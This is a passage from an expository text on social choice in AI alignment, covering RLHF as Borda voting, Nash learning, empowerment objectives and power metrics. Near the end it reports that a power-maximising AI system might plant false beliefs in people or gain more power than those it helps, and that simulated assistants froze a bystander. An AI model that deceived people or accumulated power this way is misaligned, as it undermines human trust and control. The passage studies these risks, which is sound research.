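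Loss = −Σ log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

In the fourth step, the developer looks for the policy π that maximises

(average score of the answers π gives) − λ · KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model, KL is a measure of how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If training works perfectly, each answer's new probability is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ). A small λ therefore turns small differences in score into large differences in behaviour.

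The results below assume that each vote shows what would be better for the voter. Annotators are often contractors judging answers on behalf of other people, so their votes may be a less accurate measure of anyone's welfare than the results assume. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that these contractors may not represent the society that will use the system.

### Why the fitted scores follow Borda scores

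Suppose that the reward model can give every option any score it likes, that the data contain every pair of options equally often, and that there are enough votes to reveal exactly what share of people prefer each option to each other one. At the best fit, a tiny change to any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) to zero gives

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y over z)

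where both sums run over all the other options z, and P is now the actual share of people who prefer y. The left side adds up the wins that the model predicts for y, and the right side adds up y's actual wins. Divided by the number of opponents, the right side is y's Borda score, the share of comparisons with randomly drawn alternatives that it wins.

If one option has a higher fitted score than another, the model predicts that it wins more than half of their comparisons and does better against every third option. Its predicted average win rate is therefore higher, and so is its actual one. The fitted scores therefore rank the options in the same order as their Borda scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

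In the hall example, the prompt asks how to use the hall, and the answers are the concert (A), the class (B) and the quiet room (C). Ana and Ben rank them A, B, C, and Chloe ranks them C, B, A. If each person gives 2 points to their favourite and 1 to their second choice, the concert gets 4 Borda points, the class 3 and the quiet room 2. The concert wins, although its total welfare is 6 and the quiet room's is 12.

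The Bradley–Terry scores that fit these votes are about 0.47, 0 and −0.47. If the starting model recommends each use a third of the time, training has the following effect:

| Penalty | Concert | Class | Quiet room | Expected total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 8.7 |
| λ = 1 | 50% | 31% | 19% | 7.8 |
| λ = 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 6.0 |

Every increase in reward here lowers welfare, even though the reward model fits the votes as well as any set of scores could.

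Borda scores have some merit, because they favour answers that most people find acceptable against most alternatives and penalise answers that many people love and many others hate. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice. Training then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each pair. None of this helps Chloe, because the concert wins both of its majority contests.

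### Different welfare behind the same votes

If Chloe's values were instead 1 for the concert, 2 for the class and 3 for the quiet room, her ranking and every vote would stay the same, but the totals would be 7, 6 and 5, and the concert really would be best. A method that uses only the votes has to make the same choice in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one, and adding annotators with the same rankings would not help.

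A developer could infer the strength of Chloe's preferences from how often she wavers, as inverse reinforcement learning does, if she answered the same question thousands of times. But pooled data mix a few answers from each of many people, and no answer counts for more than one vote, however strong the preference behind it. Someone who prefers X by 5 units chooses it 99.3% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 10 units chooses it 99.995% of the time, so doubling the strength of the preference hardly changes the data.

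Suppose that a third of people prefer X to Y by 10 units and the other two thirds prefer Y to X by 1.1. Each person in the larger group chooses Y about 75% of the time, so the votes split evenly overall. They would also split evenly if everybody were indifferent, even though choosing X over Y raises average welfare by 2.6 in the first population and makes no difference in the indifferent one. Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist unless the probability of a vote rises linearly with the difference in utility, which it does not in the Bradley–Terry model.

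Using the term "average welfare" here assumes that everyone's answers are equally noisy, since otherwise the noise does not give their utilities a common unit. A decisive person with small stakes and a hesitant person with large ones can give identical answers, and a system that treats consistency as a sign of strong preferences will give the decisive person too much weight.

### Near-copies and unanimous preferences

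An option's Borda score depends on which other options it is compared with. Suppose the only options are the concert and the quiet room. Two of the three people prefer the concert, so it wins. Now suppose we add two more versions of the quiet room, one with dimmer lights and one with worse chairs, which all three people like slightly less than the original. The concert still wins two thirds of its comparisons. But the original quiet room wins a third of its comparisons with the concert and all of its comparisons with the two worse versions, for an average of 78%, so it now has the highest score even though nobody's opinion of it has changed.

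In this case the copies help welfare, but they could as easily have hurt it. Language models constantly produce near-copies, since they can phrase the same answer in dozens of ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and others, which weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it. Paraphrases of one answer then split the weight between them. The developer must decide what makes two answers close, and the method's guarantee holds only if votes change gradually as answers change. My copies of the quiet room don't meet that condition, because everyone votes the same way about the chairs.

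A second failure appears when a reward model can't set each answer's score independently. A real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it computes scores from features of the answers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies *linear* reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. It proves that such a model can reverse a unanimous preference, even when trained on everyone's complete votes.

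In an example based on their construction, answers have two features, detail and warmth. Two thirds of annotators value both equally, so their utility is detail plus warmth. The rest want short answers and don't care about warmth, so their utility is minus detail.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
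| Y | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two groups rank the three answers in opposite orders, so the votes have the same pattern as in the hall and the best scores are again evenly spaced. The only linear rule that gives these scores is 0.47 × detail, with no weight on warmth. If a near-copy of Z has 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth, both groups prefer it to Z by 0.01, but the learned rule scores it lower. If the developer adds tiny variations of all three answers to the training data, including this one, the fitted weights hardly change and the rule still scores the near-copy below Z.

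If the model could score each option independently, this couldn't happen, because an option that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda score. The linear model has to use one set of weights for every comparison, and the comparisons with the largest effect on the loss determine those weights.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that the problem can still occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and limited weights. They also point out that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, than when they are thousands of people, who rarely all agree. With principles as voters, a reward model that violates unanimity could prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.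 They propose changing the data. If comparisons point equally often in every direction of the feature space and the differences are all the same size, a linear model respects unanimous preferences under some further assumptions, though it may still go against a majority.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, use the data as they are. They found an incorrect value in the proof by Ge and colleagues, but say it can be corrected and the theorem stands. Their method makes small adjustments to the scores that a linear rule gives the answers, so that the adjusted scores respect all unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. The adjustments don't carry over to new answers, so a second version also penalises the linear part for each of these preferences it reverses. On a dataset of human preferences that records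 each annotator's label, the second version's linear part went against 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model did.

These results show only what can happen. Developers often train the features along with the weights, and the linear theorem does not cover that case. Nobody has shown how often large reward models reverse a unanimous preference.

### How much welfare RLHF can lose

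Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method achieves. A method with a distortion of 4 always achieves at least a quarter of the best achievable average utility. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that unlimited comparisons are available, and that a person with utility function u prefers x to y with probability σ(η · (u(x) − u(y))). The parameter η, called β in the tea example, controls how strongly choices depend on differences in utility. At η = 10, a person choosing between options with utilities 1 and 0 almost never picks the worse one.

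Some loss is unavoidable when each person gives one comparison. Suppose a small share m of people have utility 1 for option a and 0 for everything else. The others have utility 0 for a and a tiny utility ε for every other option. Choose m so that every vote involving a splits evenly:

m · (σ(η) − ½) = (1 − m) · (σ(ηε) − ½)

When η is large, the first bracket is close to ½. When ε is small, the second is close to ηε/4. So

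m ≈ (η/2) · (1 − m)ε

The left side is the average utility of a, and (1 − m)ε is the average utility of each other option. The average utility of a is therefore about η/2 times that of any other option, yet every vote in the data is a tie. Any method can only guess which option is best, and with many options the guess will nearly always be wrong.

For RLHF without the drift penalty, Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion is at least about η and at most of order η². In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) lowered the upper limit for the Borda rule to about η when all options appear equally often, nearly closing the gap between the two limits. In that case, RLHF's worst case is roughly twice the unavoidable loss. The Copeland rule has the same upper limit.

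The bounds grow with η, so people who choose more reliably can leave a designer worse off. Reliable choices show how someone ranks the options but not how much they prefer one to another. In the limit where nobody errs, Borda has no finite bound, and older results for other voting rules get worse as the number of options grows. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) makes the measure robust to duplicate options by assuming utilities are linear in the options' features.

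Gölz and colleagues prove that with the penalty for drifting, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in η. In a version of their example with η = 10, nearly everyone has utility 0.1 for answer a, 0 for b and 1 for c, while 3 people in 10,000 have utility 1 for b and 0 for the others. Almost all the training comparisons include c, which nearly always wins. Answer a beats c about 2.7 times in 10,000, when someone in the majority chooses a by mistake or someone in the minority, who is indifferent between the two, happens to choose it. Answer b beats c about 3.5 times in 10,000, mostly because of its few supporters, so b gets a higher score than a.

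This would be harmless if the model could give answer c. But suppose the starting model almost never produces c, and the penalty prevents it from learning to. Training then favours b over a, even though b's average utility is 0.0003 and a's is 0.1, more than 300 times higher. If the developer also chooses the two answers in each pair in a correlated way, the distortion can be unbounded for a given η.

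The example relies on training comparisons that differ greatly from what the model normally writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. They suggest that public leaderboards are vulnerable to a related problem, because Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### Choosing a lottery

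*Nash learning from human feedback* replaces the single score with a model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The developer then looks for a policy whose answers people prefer to any rival policy's at least half the time. With one prompt and no drift penalty, the result is what voting theorists call a *maximal lottery*, which assigns each option a probability.

The hall example shows why a lottery may be needed. Suppose the three people sometimes err in their answers, and the stipulated numbers determine how often. Dividing those numbers by 10 puts them between 0 and 1, so this case corresponds to η = 10.

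| Comparison | Ana and Ben choose the first | Chloe chooses the first | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert or class | 73% | 2% | 49.3% |
| Class or quiet room | 73% | 0.2% | 48.8% |
| Concert or quiet room | 88% | 0.005% | 58.7% |

The class narrowly beats the concert, the quiet room narrowly beats the class, and the concert clearly beats the quiet room, so no option beats both others. The concert still has the highest Borda score, because its one win is large. The maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two: 83% for the class, 11% for the concert and 6% for the quiet room. The lottery's expected total welfare is 8.0, compared with 6 for the concert and 12 for the quiet room.

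Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of about η/2, the lowest possible from one comparison per person. This holds however the developer chose the pairs. It also holds with the drift penalty, if the policy is compared with the best one that stays as close to the starting model. The proof is that the policy Nash learning finds must at least tie with the welfare-maximising policy in a direct vote, and any policy that does so can't be worse by more than a factor of about η/2.

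This is a strong argument for Nash learning over RLHF, and Nash learning needs no new kind of feedback from annotators. But the argument is about worst cases. If Ana, Ben and Chloe answer without noise, the concert beats both alternatives and the lottery selects it every time. Adding near-copies of an option can still change the lottery, although adding exact copies can't. For an open-ended language model, developers can only approximate the right policy by training the model against versions of itself, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cautions that some of the work linking these methods to voting theory has appeared only in preprints.

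### Asking each person for more

The other repairs collect information that pooled votes lack. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study how little of this information is enough. They assume that each person's utility is linear in an answer's features and that the developer can ask people to compare answers along any direction in the feature space, such as two answers that differ only in warmth. If enough people each make one comparison, the developer can identify the answer with the highest average utility.

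The theorem also assumes that everyone's list of feature weights has length one, which is why it doesn't contradict the examples in which total welfare can't be inferred from votes. Like the equal-variance method, this assumption gives everybody a similar overall stake, so the theorem doesn't recover how much each person really has at stake.

Even on these assumptions, a developer cannot learn how utilities are spread across people from one comparison per person. Suppose a new policy has two parts, and half the population likes each part as much as the other half dislikes it. If the same people like both parts, the policy creates winners and losers, but if those who like one part dislike the other, each person's gain and loss roughly cancel. When each person votes on only one part, the results look the same in both cases. The developer can tell the cases apart if each person votes on both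 parts and the two votes are linked. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, after which a developer can apply the sum, an inequality-averse formula or an approximation of the Nash product.

The main practical requirement is a record of who gave each answer, which preference datasets usually omit. In the model, a single *graded* comparison, in which people say whether their preference is strong, works equally well. Many datasets already include such grades, though people may differ in what they call strong.

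Questions that ask for the best of three answers have a similar advantage, because someone who picks X from X, Y and Z has made two linked comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Cherapanamjeri and others that these questions identify preferences almost completely if the population has a suitable structure. Response times could also help. Chloe might choose the quiet room instantly while Ana hesitates over the concert, and a system could record this without asking further questions. But it would first have to learn how fast each person normally reads and decides, and comparing two people's times raises the same problem as comparing their brain signals.

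### A reward for every group

A developer who knows which annotators belong together can fit a separate reward model for each group and then choose a social welfare function explicitly. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues learn a reward for each party from its own comparisons, then optimise one policy for the sum of the parties' welfare, the Nash product or the welfare of the worst-off party. The paper's own proposal addresses an earlier step, deciding whose feedback to collect next when some groups' preferences are harder to predict than others'.

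In the hall, three separate reward models would distinguish Chloe's 10 from a 3, as long as she sometimes picks the option she likes less and answers often enough for those errors to show up. If she never picks the concert over the quiet room, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two options' scores grows, so the size of the gap depends on the developer's settings rather than on how strongly Chloe prefers the quiet room.

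The Bradley–Terry model also doesn't fix a zero point for each group's scores, since its predictions depend only on differences in score. Maximin and the Nash product depend on zero points, so a developer who uses either has to choose one for each group, perhaps the score of the answer that the starting model would have given.

Someone must also decide how to group the annotators. If a developer groups them by nationality but the disagreement is between experts and beginners, each group's reward model will average over that disagreement, just as pooled RLHF does. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to avoid fixed groups by fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's votes. The system can then offer several answers or pick one model at random for each reply.

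### Adding up a model's effects

All these methods combine people's opinions of answers. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, combine the effects that a model's decisions have on people once it is in use. They assume that the model repeatedly chooses between two actions and that each person's utility is linear in the actions' features. They then summarise everything the model does in one list of numbers, its *impact*:

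impact = average over situations of (difference in features) × (probability of the first action − ½)

Subtracting ½ compares the model with one that tosses a coin. A person's welfare is the sum of the impact's entries, each multiplied by the weight that person gives to the corresponding feature, so welfare is linear in the impact even though it is a complicated function of the model's parameters. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. Maximising total welfare becomes a standard problem of finding the point in a known convex set that is furthest in a given direction, and the developer can add limits on how much any person or group may lose.

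Suppose a model faces two equally common situations. In the first, acting raises Ana's welfare by 4 and lowers Chloe's by 2. In the second, acting lowers Ana's by 1 and raises Chloe's by 3. A rule against harming anyone in any single decision would block both actions. A limit on each person's overall loss would allow them, because taking both raises Ana's welfare by 1.5 on average and Chloe's by 0.5. This method needs an estimate of each person's preferences, a common scale and a forecast of the situations the model will face, so it can only be applied after the other repairs. Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate the method's consequences with data on real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, language-model answers and trolley problems.

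### Answering to influence the result

The analysis so far assumes honest votes. Under pooled RLHF, Chloe could falsely claim to prefer the class to the quiet room. The class would then tie with the concert at 4 Borda points, giving her a good chance of getting the class, which is worth 4 to her, instead of the concert, which is worth 0. This works because the reward model uses her vote on one pair to score options in other pairs.

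Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two rules under which nobody gains by lying. The first holds a separate vote on each pair of actions the model will have to choose between. Exaggerating doesn't help because a vote only records which action someone prefers, and a false vote can only move that one choice away from what the voter wants. The second is a *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and does what that person wants. A single model can have the same expected effects, so the developer doesn't have to build one for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues also cite work by Kleine Buening and others on the earlier stage, in which annotators might mislabel answers to steer the reward model. Kleine Buening and others take a median of separately fitted models, which makes lying nearly useless.

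Both honest rules discard information about welfare. Separate votes don't measure how much people care, so Ana and Ben outvote Chloe on every pair. A random dictator chooses the concert two thirds of the time and the quiet room one third of the time, for an expected total of 8, which is better than always choosing the concert. But Alipour and Goyal show that its worst case gets worse as the number of options grows. Suppose a hundred groups of equal size each have their own favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and one further option is worth 0.9 to everybody. If people choose reliably, a random dictator almost always picks a favourite, and the average utility is about 0.01, compared with 0.9 for the shared option.

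## Objectives that do not need anyone's utility function

A system that doesn't know whether Ana wants tea or coffee could unlock the kitchen so she can make either. More generally, a designer could build a system that expands what people can achieve, whatever their goals, instead of trying to learn what they want.

Helping people by giving them more options depends on most goals being easier to reach from a position with many options. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) cites a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues to support this. Under the theorem, if one action leads to everything that a second action leads to, or an exact equivalent, and to further possibilities as well, then the first action is the best choice for more reward functions than the second. The theorem guarantees nothing about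 a particular person's reward function. If the only thing someone wants is at the end of a narrow corridor, a system that keeps them in the open hall does not help them.

### Counting states and measuring control

Suppose Ana is in a lift with four buttons, one for each floor. The simplest measure of her options is the number of states she can reach, which is four. If the wiring fails and every button sends the lift to a random floor, she can still end up on any of the four, so the count stays the same although the buttons have become useless.

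*Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, detects the difference. It measures how much information a person's actions carry about later states:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the action and S is the later state. H(S) is the uncertainty about the state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If Ana presses the four buttons equally often, H(S) is 2 bits in both lifts. In the working lift, knowing the button removes all the uncertainty, so the information is 2 bits. In the broken lift it removes none, so the information is 0. Empowerment is the maximum of this information over all the ways Ana might choose her actions.

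That maximum is hard to compute, so many researchers use *effective empowerment*, the information carried by the actions a person tends to take. But if Ana lives on the third floor and always presses 3, her actions carry no information, so her effective empowerment is 0 even if the lift works perfectly.

### Helpers that increase another agent's choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained simulated helpers to give more choice to another agent, the leader, whose goal the helpers didn't know. They measured choice by the number of states the leader could reach within a set number of steps, by the uncertainty about where it would end up, or by the uncertainty about its next action.

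In one small grid, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Only helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to do this. In another grid, the apple lay in a dead end that the leader could reach without help. Far-sighted helpers kept out of the way, but some short-sighted ones blocked the entrance because the leader would have few choices inside. This is the narrow-corridor problem, and Franzmeyer and colleagues avoided it only by choosing suitable settings.

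They also tried two larger games. In the first, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and a helper trained to give the leader more choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In the second, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers and did better than helpers trained on the leader's reward, perhaps because the measure of choice gave them feedback at every step.

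In these games, choice meant uncertainty about the leader's next action. This is a strange measure of freedom, since an undecided leader scores higher than one who knows where to go. It did track success in the apple game, where it averaged 55% of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with one that moved at random. However, the helpers' training signal came directly from the leader's policy, which the leader had learned by pursuing its goal, so these two games don't show that a helper can help without any information about goals.

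### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers often accept a long suggestion from an AI assistant and then have to repair the part that guessed wrongly what they wanted. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, propose a method called Empower, which trains the assistant to write only the predictable parts. It works as follows:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
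2. Use a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows, one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.34. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

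This relates to empowerment because an action can't carry more information about the future than there was uncertainty about the action. If anyone could have predicted the next line, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence over the program. When the assistant writes that line, the programmer sooner reaches a point where their choice makes a difference. However, a choice that is hard to predict isn't necessarily important. Whether to call a variable *i* or *j* may be as hard to predict as which of two algorithms to use, and the method leaves both to the programmer.

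Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competition problems, with language models simulating the programmer. In one pairing of models, the simulated programmer solved 17.6% of the problems with Empower and 7.0% with the best alternative assistant. In another, the figures were 21.8% and 19.8%, a difference smaller than the statistical uncertainty. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 192% over one alternative, matches only the largest gap in its tables.

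They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people, who each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The comparison assistant was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
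| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People clearly preferred the assistant that interrupted less and wrote less. The study doesn't show whether this was because it stopped at decisions, since the comparison assistant's suggestions were almost twice as long. An assistant that stopped at random after about 44 characters would have been a useful third option.

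### Helping one person at another's expense

Both experiments measured only how well the helper served one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues added a bystander. Their simulated world is a five-by-five grid containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal, and when one of them reaches it, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant learns either to maximise the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps or to help the user reach the goal it infers they have.

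Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Share of layouts, when it maximises the user's empowerment | Share of layouts, when it serves the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
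| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results for the two weaker assistants but very different results for the two stronger ones. The assistant that served an inferred goal often froze the bystander when they came near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the goal. The other assistant estimated the user's options by assuming the bystander moved at random, so it already allowed for the movements and had less reason to stop them.

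A measure based on reachable states could miss some of this harm. The bystander may still be able to reach a square even though the assistant now decides when anyone gets there. Effective empowerment falls in such cases because the bystander's own actions make less difference.

The percentages don't estimate how often assistants would disempower people in homes or offices. The program that generated the layouts boxed the user in at the start so that the assistant would have something to do. Under the comparison with a random assistant, some failures to help also count as harm. In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user, whereas an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let them out. The experiment does show that an assistant can take away a bystander's control without being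 instructed to, and that the choice of objective greatly affects how often this happens.

To avoid disempowering the bystander, Yang and colleagues trained another assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 layouts where maximizing only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. They weighted the two people equally and say that nothing in the problem determines the right weights.

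### A score for everyone's power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an objective that covers a whole population, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised version from axioms. The system assesses how well each person could attain each goal they might have, without trying to learn which goals they actually have. A goal here is a set of states the person would like the world to be in.

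If the goal already holds, the person's chance C of attaining it counts as 1. Otherwise, C is the expected chance at the next step multiplied by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, a goal that the person is sure to reach in two steps gets 0.81. A person's power, in bits, is then

I = log₂ Σ C²

where the sum runs over all possible goals. Four goals that the person can attain for certain give log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and four that the person can attain with a probability of 0.5 give log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0. The table compares this with the other two measures for Ana's lift, ignoring discounting and counting each floor as a possible goal.

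| Lift | Reachable floors | Empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every button works | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Each button works half the time and otherwise picks another floor at random | 4 | 0.21 bits | 0 bits |
| Every button picks a random floor | 4 | 0 bits | −2 bits |
| Every button leads to the same floor | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Squaring the chances makes reliable control worth more than many small chances. The axioms require only an exponent above 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, partly because a person in full control then scores as far above zero as a person whose outcomes are left to chance scores below it.

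The formula also accounts for human error. Suppose people choose with the noise described earlier for Ana's tea, at β = 2. As a menu grows, they less often pick the option they intended, and their power peaks at about six options. A system that maximised empowerment would keep adding options past that point.

For similar reasons, the system has an incentive to check what people mean. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, is equally likely to make a mistake when confirming, and discounts each step by 1%. Obeying at once gives them a score of 0.89 for getting what they want. Asking for one confirmation raises this to 0.96, and asking for a second lowers it slightly because of the added delay. The system also has a reason to commit publicly to how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what their instructions will do.

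The next step combines people's power into one score:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Here the sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the score favours those with little power. With ξ = 1, two people who have 4 bits between them score as follows:

| Bits of power | Calculation | P |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | −log₂ (1/4 + 1/4) | 1.00 |
| 3 and 1 | −log₂ (1/8 + 1/2) | 0.68 |
| 4 and 0 | −log₂ (1/16 + 1) | −0.09 |

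In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham choose ξ = 1 because it protects a person's last bit, a choice between two options. If two people have one bit each, taking one person's bit lowers the score however much the other gains. But this protection holds only when one other person gains. If three people have one bit each, taking one person's bit raises the score if the other two each end up with more than 2 bits. More generally, according to the 2026 paper, a person's last bit is safe against gains to k other people who start with one bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against a million others would require a ξ of about 20, which makes the formula behave much like maximin.

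A birth lowers the score because every extra person adds to the sum inside the logarithm. For example, one person with 2 bits of power scores 2, while two such people score 1. A death raises the score unless the dead person stays on the list with no power. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings, as they do for welfare.

The system then adds up over time and averages over uncertainty. In the simplest version, the long-term score is

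L = −log₂ E[Σ γᵗ · 2^(−ηPₜ)]

where Pₜ is the combined score t steps from now, γ is now the system's own discount factor, and η sets the aversion to ups and downs. With η = 1 and no discounting, two days at 1 score 0, while a day at 2 and a day at 0 score −0.32. The system chooses actions with higher scores more often but doesn't always choose the highest, because Heitzig and Potham expect the formula to miss some aspects of power.

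The 2025 version was tested in a small grid with one robot and one person behind a locked door. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that helpful behaviour can emerge without information about what the person wants, but a test with only one person couldn't evaluate the rule for combining people's power. The 2026 paper contains theorems but no new experiments.

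### Deciding who controls the hall

The objective favours arrangements that give people control over how the hall is used. Suppose each person might want any of the three uses, everyone votes for the use they want, and ξ = 1.

| Arrangement | Power of each person | P |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, with a random choice if all three differ | 0.25 | −1.33 |
| Always a concert | 0 | −1.58 |
| A randomly chosen person decides | −0.11 | −1.70 |
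| Ana always decides | Ana 1.58, Ben and Chloe −1.58 | −2.66 |

Of these four, the system would choose the vote. Ana and Ben would then outvote Chloe and get the concert, as they would under pooled human feedback. The vote has the advantage that people can change their minds next week, but Chloe's large stake has no effect on the result.

The objective therefore still compares people. It treats every goal as equally important to attain, whoever holds it. Heitzig and Potham point out that this prevents a utility monster from dominating, since no one's chance of attaining a goal can exceed 1. The objective does this by ignoring how much each person has at stake, as the narrow scaling methods did.

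### What the designer still has to choose

Someone has to write the list of possible goals. Suppose the list for the hall contains thirty kinds of concert and one quiet room. A person who can attain all of them has 4.95 bits of power, and closing the quiet room reduces this only to 4.91. If the list instead had one entry for concerts and thirty for different kinds of quiet, losing the concerts would reduce the person's power by the same small amount.

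Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others, which could distort the result or allow manipulation. They suggest making every state in the system's model of the world a possible goal, but the list of goals then depends on how finely the model divides up the world, which is also a choice. They also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them and updating the weights from behaviour. This would be sensible, but it moves the system back towards an assistance game, with the inference problems that the approach was meant to avoid.

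The system also needs a model of how people would act if they had each goal, including their habits, the social norms they follow and how reliably they choose (β). Armstrong and Mindermann call this model the *planner* and showed that it can't be separated from a person's goals by watching behaviour alone. With β = 2 the best menu has about six options, but with β = 1 it has two. A designer who underestimates a group's competence therefore gives the system a reason to offer that group fewer options, which can be insulting as well as inaccurate.

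### Where power and welfare come apart

Power has one clear advantage over people's preferences as a target, because a system can't raise its score by making people easier to please. The score doesn't depend on what people want, so a woman who has stopped wanting an education still gains power when a school opens. Heitzig and Potham took their inspiration from Sen's capability approach. When nobody knows people's goals, power is a reasonable guide to the welfare of adults who can use their options.

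An objective based on power is a poor guide to the welfare of anyone who can't use that power to improve their own life. A dying patient may be in severe pain but awake and able to attain eight goals, which gives 3 bits of power. Sedation would relieve the pain but leave only two attainable goals, or 1 bit, so the objective counts it as a loss even if comfort is one of the two. A defender can reply that the system should give the patient control of the drug pump, which adds an option and lets the patient decide. This is a good answer for a patient who can operate the pump, but it doesn't help an infant or a dog.

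An infant can carry out hardly any plans, but because the objective counts future power, the system would still keep the child alive, healthy and learning. A happy childhood and a miserable one would score the same, though, if they produced equally capable adults. The formula omits animals because its sum covers only humans. A designer could add them, along with a model of how a hen, for example, would pursue each possible goal. The hen would then score higher when someone opened its cage, but relieving its pain would count only if the pain had limited what it could do.

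The lift example has the same gap. Being stuck on one floor scores 0 whether that floor is a garden or a furnace room, while being sent at random to one of four pleasant floors scores −2. If the only options were being stuck in the furnace room and being sent to a random pleasant floor, a system that maximised power would choose the furnace room, unless the heat reduced what Ana could do later.

### False beliefs and disabled buttons

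Heitzig and Potham list several effects of their objective that many people would find alarming. The system might give people false beliefs about each other. Suppose Ana and Ben could repair the hall together, but each expects the other not to turn up. If the system tells each of them that the other has promised to come, both will come and gain options. The system may also acquire more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

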